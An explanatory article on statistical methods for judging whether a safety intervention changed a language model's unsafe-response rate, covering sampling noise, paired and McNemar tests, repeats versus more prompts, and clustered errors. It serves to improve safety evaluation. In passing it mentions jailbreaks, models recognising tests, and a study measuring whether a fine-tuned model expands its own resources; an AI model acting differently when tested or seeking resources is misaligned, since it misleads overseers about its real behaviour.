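# Statistical evidence that a safety intervention changed a deployed model's behaviour

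## What a before-and-after evaluation of one model measures

An *intervention* is a change that a developer makes to a language model after release to make it safer, such as further training, a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), or a filter that blocks certain answers. To find out whether an intervention worked, the developer usually runs the same safety evaluation on the old and new versions and compares the share of unsafe answers.

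OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison in October 2025, in an addendum to the system card (the safety documentation) for its model GPT-5. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version it launched on October 3, used language models to grade the answers, and estimated that responses falling short of its standard had dropped by 65 to 80%. The meaning of that estimate depends on what went into the comparison and how broadly the reader wants to generalise from it.

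### What the two runs compare

A before-and-after evaluation tests a *configuration*, which is the weights (the numbers that training sets) together with everything else that affects the answers, such as the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, and whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three quarters was subtly harmful, then measured how often it declined chances to expand its own resources. With reasoning switched on, the model declined about as often as a version trained only on sound advice, but with reasoning switched off, the same weights did 30 percentage points worse. A developer who ran the "before" test with reasoning off and the "after" test with reasoning on could mistake the effect of that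 setting for a successful intervention.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, makes results more repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it for that reason alone, because the model then behaves differently from the one the evaluator set out to study.

Both configurations should also answer the same prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) explains that when the prompts differ, it is hard to tell the effect of an intervention from the effect of the context. A *judge*, either a person or another model, then labels each response safe or unsafe.

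### The unsafe rate and its change

Language models usually draw each answer at random from a range of possible ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. It makes sense, then, to give each prompt a probability. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, set this up formally, and their definition carries over directly. Fix a configuration and a prompt, number i in a set of M prompts. The prompt's *unsafe rate*, pᵢ, is the probability that the judge labels a response to it unsafe. (If the judge is itself erratic, pᵢ describes the model and the judge together.)

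The unsafe rate of the whole set is the plain average, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M. Write qᵢ for the rate of the same prompt after the intervention. The change is then

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ),

and a negative Δ means fewer unsafe responses.

An evaluator has to estimate pᵢ and qᵢ from a handful of yes-or-no responses, often just one per prompt. Kher and colleagues point out that a single response cannot distinguish a prompt with a true rate of 0.6 from one with a true rate of 0.99. Averaging across prompts helps a good deal because the errors on individual prompts partly cancel. The share of unsafe responses across 200 prompts can therefore be a decent estimate of the average rate, even when the rate for each prompt remains unclear.

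An average refusal rate can hide individual prompts that the model rarely refuses, which an attacker could find and exploit. Kher and colleagues repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts, and it refused most of them nearly every time. They nonetheless estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one of the prompts less than 2% of the time.

### An example with 200 prompts

An invented example will serve throughout. A developer has 200 prompts, and collects one response to each before an intervention and one after it. Before, 30 of the responses are unsafe; after, 18 are. Matching the two runs prompt by prompt gives this:

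| | Safe after | Unsafe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 162 | 8 | 170 |
| Unsafe before | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The observed unsafe rate fell from 15% to 9%, a drop of 6 percentage points, or 40% relative to the starting rate. These two measures are easy to confuse. OpenAI's 65 to 80% is a relative figure. A 70% relative reduction could be a fall from 50% to 15% or from 0.5% to 0.15%, which would describe very different products.

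The total fell by 12 because 20 prompts became safe and 8 became unsafe. These 28 prompts are *flips*, meaning prompts whose label differs between the two runs. Because responses are random, some prompts would flip between two runs of an unchanged model, so we can't yet conclude that the intervention fixed the 20 or caused the 8.

### Three claims from one set of data

Suppose the developer announces that "the unsafe rate went down". This could mean at least three things, and the 200 pairs of responses support some of them much more strongly than others.

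It could mean that the rate went down *on these prompts*, which is a claim about Δ for only the 200 prompts on the list. The only randomness that matters is then in the responses and the judge's labels. Collecting more responses per prompt reduces it, and with unlimited responses it would disappear. This narrow claim is sometimes enough, such as when the list consists of 200 attacks already in circulation and the developer wants to know whether the fix works against them.

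More often the developer means that the rate went down *on prompts of this kind*, with the 200 standing in for a larger population of similar prompts. The result then also depends on which prompts happened to be on the list. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed list *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population *generalized accuracy*. The same data give a less certain estimate of generalized accuracy than of benchmark accuracy. NIST points out in its announcement of the work, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the population behind them. The same can be true of one model before and after an intervention.

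Miller puts the two kinds of luck into one formula. Treat the score on a prompt as that prompt's long-run average plus a random part that varies from response to response. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the overall average (its squared typical error) is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Repeating prompts reduces only the variance within prompts. In Miller's worked case, where the prompts' long-run averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one response per prompt to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. Only adding prompts reduces the rest. In a before-and-after comparison, the variance between prompts is the variation in the change in each prompt's rate, qᵢ − pᵢ. The choice of prompts hardly matters if the intervention lowers every rate by about the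 same amount, but a different 200 prompts might have given a different result if it lowers some rates to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

All of this assumes that someone drew the prompts at random from a population, which Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. In practice, people who write safety prompts write what occurs to them, often as variations on one idea, so the claim extends at most to the prompts that such people would go on to write. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of Miller's paper, presents the average over the hypothetical population as the real object of interest. That seems too strong for safety work, as the list of known attacks shows, but most readers do take a score to mean that average.

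The most ambitious reading is that the rate fell *in real use*. That rate depends on which conversations users start, and the 200 prompts are not a sample of those conversations, so a margin of error computed from them leaves out this source of randomness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations give limited evidence about how often a behaviour will occur after release, because they cover too little, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models can generally recognise them as tests. Developers often choose hard prompts on purpose. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, its blog post on the October update, that it selected test cases because they were likely to draw bad responses, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

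Unrepresentative prompts can distort not only the size of an improvement but also its direction. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that the 200 prompts split into 100 elaborate jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) and 100 ordinary-looking requests, and that the observed shares are the exact rates. Unsafe responses fell from 24 to 8 among the jailbreaks but rose from 6 to 10 among the ordinary requests, so the totals are still 30 and 18. If jailbreaks make up 1% of the relevant traffic and ordinary requests 99%, the rate of unsafe responses in real use rose from about 6.2% to about 10%.

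One remedy is to take the prompts from real traffic. Williams and colleagues start from de-identified conversations with a previously deployed model, keep the opening of each conversation fixed, and regenerate the next response. Results on such prompts come much closer to describing real use, as long as users keep asking for similar things. However, a lower rate in the second run does not establish that the intervention lowered it, since something else, such as the judge, may have changed between the two runs.

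### Why one model is a sample of one

Thousands of responses from one model, collected before and after an intervention, can show very precisely how that model's behaviour changed, but not how many other models the intervention would work on. Collecting more responses doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same model. Similarly, a doctor could measure one patient's blood pressure a thousand times before a drug and a thousand times after it without learning how many other patients the drug would help.

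Two models trained from the same recipe can differ because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 small models, several from each of 25 recipes for the original training data. They collected about 64,000 responses to jailbreak prompts from every model, far more than most evaluations collect. Even so, estimating a recipe's average rate of non-refusal from a single model had a *standard error* (how far chance alone typically moves an estimate from the true value) of 3.44 percentage points. This is the error in estimating a rate, and some of the variation would cancel when measuring a change in the rate before and after an intervention on the same model. The error may also be different for commercial models, which are much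 larger than the billion-parameter models in this study.

When an intervention involves training the model, its measured effect depends partly on chance in the training run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the same harmless-looking fine-tuning five times and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of that gap came from randomness in the responses. Fine-tuning on these datasets made the models more harmful every time, though the size of the increase sometimes varied. By contrast, when Kaplan repeated fine-tunes with a second seed, the results agreed within their margins of error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not a safety study, notes that comparing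 two training recipes by one run each assumes that running a recipe again would return the same score. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the error bar that evaluators usually quote.

How much variation between training runs matters depends on what the developer claims. The claim that the version now in service is less often unsafe than the version it replaced needs no second training run, because it concerns only those two configurations. A single before-and-after pair is only one data point for the broader claim that the training method makes models safer. A new system prompt or a fixed filter involves no retraining, so there is no training seed to account for, but another company's model may respond to the same system prompt quite differently. Finding out requires testing the prompt on other models.

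### Four statistical terms

A *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention had changed nothing. Because the calculation assumes that nothing changed, it cannot measure how likely that assumption is. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean there is a 3% probability that the intervention did nothing, though it is very often read that way. The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose developers test 1,000 interventions, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing, and count any p-value below 0.05 as a success. If the test catches 80 of the 100 that work, it will also pass about 45 of the 900 that do nothing, so about 36% of the 125 successes will be interventions that did nothing.

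A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. For large samples, Miller computes it as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Depending on the claim, repeating the study means sampling new responses to the same prompts or sampling new prompts as well.

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, which permits statements such as "there is a 90% probability that the rate fell". For example, if the prior for a single prompt treats every unsafe-response rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after one unsafe response the posterior has a mean of two thirds and a central 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.99.

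## How sampling noise makes an unchanged model look changed

Suppose the developer runs the 200 prompts twice without changing the model. On 160 of the prompts the model never gives an unsafe response, and on the other 40 it gives one half the time, so the true unsafe rate is 10% in both runs. Each run produces about 20 unsafe responses, but on partly different prompts. Each of the 40 prompts has an even chance of getting a different label in the second run, so 20 labels change on average.

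The totals also match in only about 9% of such pairs of runs. In about 11% of pairs, the second run has at least six fewer unsafe responses than the first, for instance 17 after 23. A developer who had added a system prompt that had no effect between those two runs could report a 26% reduction.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. The model then computes the next probabilities from the text so far, including the new token, so one early draw can decide whether the model refuses or helps.

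In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often sampling noise affects refusals. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the five seeds. Two single runs labelled only safe or unsafe would disagree less often, because five responses have more chances to differ than two and some of the disagreements were between a refusal and a partial answer.

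In the same experiment, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts still got more than one label at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and every run should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this kind of variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which a user can't control, affects the order in which the server's chips add numbers.

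These tiny rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that word on. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions. With code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were the same. That fix slows the main calculation by about 20%, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the fix's results still depend on the type of chip.

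How much rounding changes a total score depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, using a common 16-bit number format. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, it reached 9.15 percentage points for one reasoning model, whose long answers have many places where a near tie can occur. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers. These set-ups differ more than two runs on one server would, but a developer who tests through a provider may not know whether the hardware changed between runs.

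Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. A seed controls the random draws but doesn't affect the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). It helps even less in a before-and-after comparison, because an intervention that shifts the probabilities can make the same draws pick different tokens.

Responses with different wording can still get the same label, though. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0 gave five identical responses on only 17.6% of prompts, but the labels disagreed on only 9.2%. On nine prompts, the judge gave different labels to five identical responses, so at least 9 of the model's 81 label disagreements came from the judge alone.

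An *agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, adds another source of variation. Its tools can respond differently or at different speeds, and each result feeds into the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times each, on a benchmark of 500 software repairs. The best and worst scores among ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens matched, but then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The two runs then looked in different places, and only the second fixed the bug.

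At temperature 0, runs diverged later, but their scores were no steadier. The setting also cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's advice not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested another coding agent at temperature 0, with and without a simulated user who stepped in only after a failed first attempt. This happened to produce two sets of first attempts from the same configuration, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. Safety tests of agents may be more or less noisy than these coding tasks, but they share the same sources of variation.

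### The variance of a measured change

How much sampling noise affects a measured change depends on each prompt's unsafe rate. If an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one scores 0, the score for a prompt with unsafe rate pᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This variance is zero when the rate is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when the rate is one half.

Now collect K responses to the prompt before the intervention and K after it. Averaging K independent responses divides the variance by K. The measured change for this prompt is the second average minus the first, and because the two sets of responses are independent, their variances add up to

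[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] / K,

where qᵢ is the unsafe rate afterwards. Averaging the measured changes over n prompts divides the typical value of this quantity by n. Nothing more is needed for a claim about these n prompts alone.

If the prompts stand in for a larger population, the variance across prompts of the true change qᵢ − pᵢ, also divided by n, comes on top. Call that variance V, and write W for the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus the mean of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). Then

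variance of the measured change = (V + W/K) / n,

and V drops out when the claim concerns only the prompts on the list. The standard error is the square root of the result. This is Miller's formula for a single score, applied to a difference.

For the unchanged model, every true change is zero, so V is zero. The 40 borderline prompts each contribute a variance of 0.25 and the other 160 contribute none, so the mean is 0.05 per run, and adding the two runs gives W = 0.10. With one response per prompt, the variance of the measured change is 0.10/200 = 0.0005, which is a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. An apparent drop of 3 points is therefore unremarkable with one response per prompt, at about 1.3 standard deviations from zero, but is more than four standard deviations from zero with ten.

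Even with ten responses before the intervention and ten after, the measured change in the unsafe response rate on a single borderline prompt has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A drop from six unsafe responses to four is therefore little evidence that the intervention helped with that prompt.

The average unsafe rate alone doesn't determine the noise. Three unchanged models could all have a rate of 10% on 200 prompts and behave very differently from run to run:

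| Unsafe rates of the 200 prompts | Average flips between two single runs | Standard deviation of the measured change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts at 100%, 180 at 0% | 0 | 0 points |
| 40 prompts at 50%, 160 at 0% | 20 | 2.2 points |
| All 200 prompts at 10% | 36 | 3.0 points |

Real evaluations tend to mix items that get the same result on every run with items that don't. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test items, of which 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. So 28 is not a surprising number of flips in the developer's original before-and-after table. The imbalance between the 20 prompts that became safe and the 8 that became unsafe is more informative, and paired tests are designed to assess it.

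### More repeats or more prompts

Repeats reduce W/K but not V, so their value depends on which of the two is larger. Wang (2025) measured both for differences between models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calling them *prediction noise*, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. The study compared every pair of models question by question on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and other skills, for more than 100,000 pairs in all.

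Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to the answers. The closest case to a safety intervention is a pair of training runs that started from the same version of one model. For that pair, data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise on the software-repair benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues also used. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of the prediction noise in a single run of the benchmark.

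Repeats help this much because the same questions are hard for similar models. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation in difficulty and leaves the randomness of the answers, which averaging over repeats reduces. For two models that each get half the questions right on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest difference that would reach a p-value of 0.05 at about 8 points with one answer per question. Averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

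Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, for evaluations with one answer per question, the variance of the difference is about a(1 − a)/n, where a is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. For an unsafe rate of 10% and 200 prompts, this gives a standard error of 2.1 points, close to the 2.2 of the unchanged model. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule would need to be checked on refusals.

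The same measurements show why a low temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. On one programming benchmark, total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8 and data noise was the larger part at 0.2. Lowering the temperature reduced prediction noise, which repeats could also have reduced, but increased data noise, which repeats can't reduce.

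Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, for 15,840 scored runs. They estimated that repeating the test without limit would shrink the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out.

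The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues studied the score of a single model, which includes all the variation between easy and hard problems. Most of that variation cancels in a before-and-after difference. For the unchanged model with 40 borderline prompts, unlimited repeats would shrink the confidence interval around the measured change to zero, but would narrow the interval around the unsafe rate by at most a third if the prompts are treated as a sample from a population. The 14% figure also comes from a temperature of 0.3 and a benchmark with few problems of middling difficulty, as Zhou and colleagues stress.

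V is no longer zero when an intervention works on some prompts and not on others. For example, a new system prompt might eliminate unsafe responses on 20 of the 40 borderline prompts and have no effect on the other 20, so that the true rate falls from 10% to 5%. V is then 0.0225 and W is 0.075. The table below gives the standard errors of the measured change in percentage points, with the same number of responses before and after. The last row assumes that the larger set has the same mix of prompts.

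| Design | Claim about the tested prompts only | Claim about prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 response each | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 200 prompts, 10 responses each | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 200 prompts, unlimited responses | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Sampling ten responses to each of 200 prompts takes the same amount of computing as sampling one response to each of 2,000. If the 200 prompts include every attack the developer cares about, only repeated sampling can make the estimate more precise. For a claim about a wider population of prompts, the 2,000 prompts are clearly better, and sampling more than ten responses to each of the original 200 hardly helps.

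Even where repeated runs help, detecting small changes takes many of them. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a typical agent in their study would need about 9 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement.

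New prompts cost money as well, especially if an expert has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget, and the same derivation works for a change:

best K = √[(W / V) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one more pair of responses)],

where a pair is one response before the intervention and one after. In the example of the partly effective system prompt, W/V is 3.3, so ten responses per prompt are the best choice if a new prompt costs about as much as 30 pairs of responses. A test case written by a doctor could easily cost more than that. A template can produce prompts for almost nothing, but near-copies of one prompt tell the developer less than the formula assumes, because it treats prompts as independent.

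A developer doesn't know V and W in advance, and cannot separate them with one response per prompt. With only one response each, about 20 prompts seem to switch between fully safe and fully unsafe even though the model is unchanged, exactly as if something had affected a few prompts strongly. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs, which they found was enough for rough estimates. The pilot needs a correction because the spread of the measured changes across prompts includes leftover response noise as well as V. When Wang skipped that correction with five answers per question, the estimate of the data noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. The repeats must also be independent, because ten copies of an answer the provider has stored contain no more information than one.

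### Retesting only the failures

Rerunning only the failed prompts after changing a model can make a useless intervention look very effective. In the first run of the unchanged model, about 20 prompts draw an unsafe response. Each has an unsafe rate of one half, so about 10 of them will pass on a second try even if the intervention does nothing.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The failing prompts got onto the list partly through bad luck in the first run, and that luck won't necessarily repeat in the second. The opposite happens among the prompts that passed. About 20 of them are borderline prompts that happened to get safe responses, and about 10 of those would fail if retested. A rerun of all 200 prompts would therefore find about 20 unsafe responses, as before.

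The size of the false improvement depends on how much the unsafe rate varies between prompts. If 20 prompts always fail, all 20 fail again and there is no false improvement. If all 200 prompts have an unsafe rate of 10%, about 18 of 20 failures will pass the retest. Larsen's data suggest that real prompts can fall well between these extremes. Among prompts that drew at least one compliant response from a model, the median prompt would need two tries on average to draw one, a compliance rate of about one half.

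A partial retest can exaggerate an improvement even when the whole list does improve. In the developer's original example, 10 of the 30 prompts that drew unsafe responses before the intervention also did so afterwards, as did 8 prompts that had previously drawn safe ones. A developer who retested only the original 30 would miss those 8 and report a 67% reduction instead of 40%.

Rerunning the whole list avoids the problem. If that isn't practical, the developer can rerun the failed prompts on both the old and the new version and compare the two fresh sets of responses. For the unchanged model, both versions would then give about 10 unsafe responses out of 20, and the apparent improvement would disappear. A test set built from prompts that once drew an unsafe answer can also be a fair test of an intervention, as long as the developer doesn't reuse those original answers as the "before" measurement.

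## Frequentist tests for a change in the unsafe rate

In the developer's original example, 30 of the 200 prompts drew an unsafe response before the intervention and 18 did afterwards. A frequentist test calculates a p-value for this fall under the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the intervention changed nothing. The p-value depends on whether the analyst compares only the two totals or also uses the results for each prompt.

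### Comparing only the totals

Someone reading a published safety report may have nothing but the totals. In that case Miller treats the two runs as independent samples and adds their variances. The variance of a share p of n responses is p(1 − p)/n, so

before: 0.15 × 0.85 / 200 = 0.00064

after: 0.09 × 0.91 / 200 = 0.00041.

The sum is 0.00105, and its square root gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The observed fall of 6 points is 1.85 standard errors. A normal distribution has 6.4% of its probability at least that far from zero in either direction, so p = 0.064. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.3 points to a rise of 0.3. Most researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so on this analysis the developer could not claim a significant change.

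This calculation would be right if the two runs had used different prompts. Because they used the same ones, it discards useful information.

### Why pairing helps

A *paired comparison* works with the change on each prompt. Score a prompt −1 if it went from unsafe to safe (20 prompts), +1 if it went from safe to unsafe (8 prompts) and 0 if its label stayed the same (172 prompts). The mean is −12/200, the same fall of 6 points. The variance of the 200 scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

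28/200 − 0.06² = 0.1364.

Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% interval now runs from −11.1 to −0.9 points. The fall is 2.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.022.

The standard error shrank because the same prompts tend to draw unsafe responses in both runs. If the runs had nothing in common, about 3 prompts would have drawn an unsafe response both times (200 × 0.15 × 0.09). In fact 10 did. A list with many difficult prompts raises both totals, and this shared part cancels in the difference. In general,

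variance of the difference = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two runs rise and fall together across prompts. In the example, the correlation between the runs is 0.36, which cuts the variance by 35%. Without pairing, the developer would need about 307 prompts in each run to get the same precision.

Pairing helps only if some prompts are riskier than others. For the unchanged model with 40 borderline prompts, an unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 3.0 points instead of the true 2.2. If every prompt had a rate of 10%, the true figure would also be 3.0 and pairing would not help. Miller expects pairing to help somewhat nearly always, since even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions, and recommends publishing the correlation between the two sets of scores. Readers can use it to calculate the paired standard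 error from the two separate standard errors.

Checking whether two error bars overlap cannot replace a paired test. The separate 95% intervals here are 10.1% to 19.9% before the intervention and 5.0% to 13.0% after it. They overlap, but the paired interval for the change excludes zero.

### The McNemar test

The paired calculation still relies on a normal approximation. The exact McNemar test avoids it by counting the items whose outcome changed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which used the test to compare two language models on Yiddish, describes discarding the items that both models got right or both got wrong, then treating each remaining item as a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis.

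Of the developer's 28 flips, 8 went in the unsafe direction. The probability of 8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0178. An equal imbalance in the other direction would be just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.036. A developer who is sure that the intervention can't do harm might prefer the one-sided value of 0.018, but safety interventions sometimes backfire, and choosing a side after seeing the data simply halves the p-value.

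Textbook examples of the McNemar test often involve fixed outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. A language model's responses are random, so it isn't obvious that the coin-toss argument still holds. To see that it does, take a prompt with unsafe rate p before the intervention and q after it, and sample the two responses independently. Then

probability of a flip from unsafe to safe = p(1 − q)

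probability of a flip from safe to unsafe = (1 − p)q.

The difference between the two probabilities is p − q. If the intervention didn't change this prompt's rate, both equal p(1 − p), so a flip is equally likely to go either way, whether the rate is 1% or 50%. The test therefore doesn't assume that a prompt has a "true" label. It does require independent results, so the judge shouldn't see the two responses together.

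A small p-value is evidence that the intervention changed some of the rates, but it doesn't identify which ones. The p-value can also be large when big changes cancel out. If an intervention made the responses to 60 prompts safe and the responses to 60 others unsafe, the McNemar test would give a p-value of 1. Because the test discards prompts that didn't flip, its p-value doesn't measure the size of the change, so a confidence interval is needed as well. If 20 responses became safe and 8 became unsafe, p = 0.036 whether the list has 200 prompts or 20,000, but the unsafe rate falls by 6 percentage points on the shorter list and by 0.06 points on the longer one.

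### Several responses per prompt

With ten responses to each prompt before the intervention and ten after it, the developer has 2,000 pairs of responses. Treating these pairs as independent is a mistake, as Miller warns, because ten responses to one prompt carry information about only that prompt.

In the earlier example, where a system prompt fixed 20 of 40 borderline prompts, analysing the data as 2,000 separate pairs would give a standard error of about 0.7 points. The true standard error for a claim about prompts of this kind is 1.2 points.

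The correct procedure is to average first. For each prompt, compute the share of unsafe responses before and after, and subtract one from the other to get a change dᵢ. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the 200 changes divided by √200. This figure suits a claim about prompts of this kind but is too large for a claim about only the prompts on the list. With K responses per prompt on each side, the standard error for the narrower claim is

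(1/n) × √( Σ [p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) + q̂ᵢ(1 − q̂ᵢ)] / (K − 1) ),

where p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ are the observed unsafe shares for prompt i. The formula needs at least two responses per prompt. With a single response, the developer has to use the wider standard error for both claims.

The *bootstrap* reaches a similar answer by simulation. The analyst draws 200 prompts at random from the list, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps all its responses, before and after. The analyst computes the change in the unsafe rate, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual responses instead of whole prompts would repeat the mistake of treating the 2,000 pairs as independent.

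Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, for which the formula suffices. The bootstrap is more useful for ratios such as the relative reduction. The developer's 40% reduction has a 95% interval from about 6% to 62%, based on a normal approximation on the logarithm of the ratio.

A *permutation test* gives a p-value for the average change in the unsafe rate. It swaps the "before" and "after" responses of randomly chosen prompts, recomputes the average change, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a change at least as large as the observed one. With one response per prompt, this is the same as the exact McNemar test.

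### Paraphrases and prompts from one source

Suppose the 200 prompts consist of 40 attacks, each worded five ways. An intervention that stops one wording will probably stop the other four.

*Clustered standard errors* allow for this overlap. Put related prompts into groups, or clusters, and let d̄ be the average change over all n prompts. Then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters [ Σ over prompts in the cluster (dᵢ − d̄) ]² ).

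The clustered standard error differs from the ordinary one because it adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the prompts in a cluster behave independently, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The sums are larger when the prompts move together, which increases the standard error. When all the prompts in a cluster change in exactly the same way, each cluster counts as one observation.

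Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for single scores. In a before-and-after comparison, some of the difficulty that related questions share cancels out, but the differences are still clustered if the intervention works on some attacks and not on others.

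A rule of thumb from survey sampling helps with planning. If each cluster has m prompts and the correlation between prompts in a cluster is ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five wordings per attack and a correlation of 0.25 between their measured changes, the variance doubles. The developer's standard error rises from 2.6 to 3.7 points, the interval becomes −13.2 to +1.2, and the p-value rises to about 0.10.

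That correction applies to the claim about attacks of this kind. The McNemar p-value of 0.036 remains valid for the claim that something changed on these 200 prompts. The model draws each response separately, so if no rate changed, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others, even among paraphrases. The developer can therefore have good evidence of a change on these prompts but weak evidence that it extends to new attacks.

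*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the rule of thumb on real results. The first benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, produces many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, ten from each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Problems from the same template were so similar that going from five per template to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

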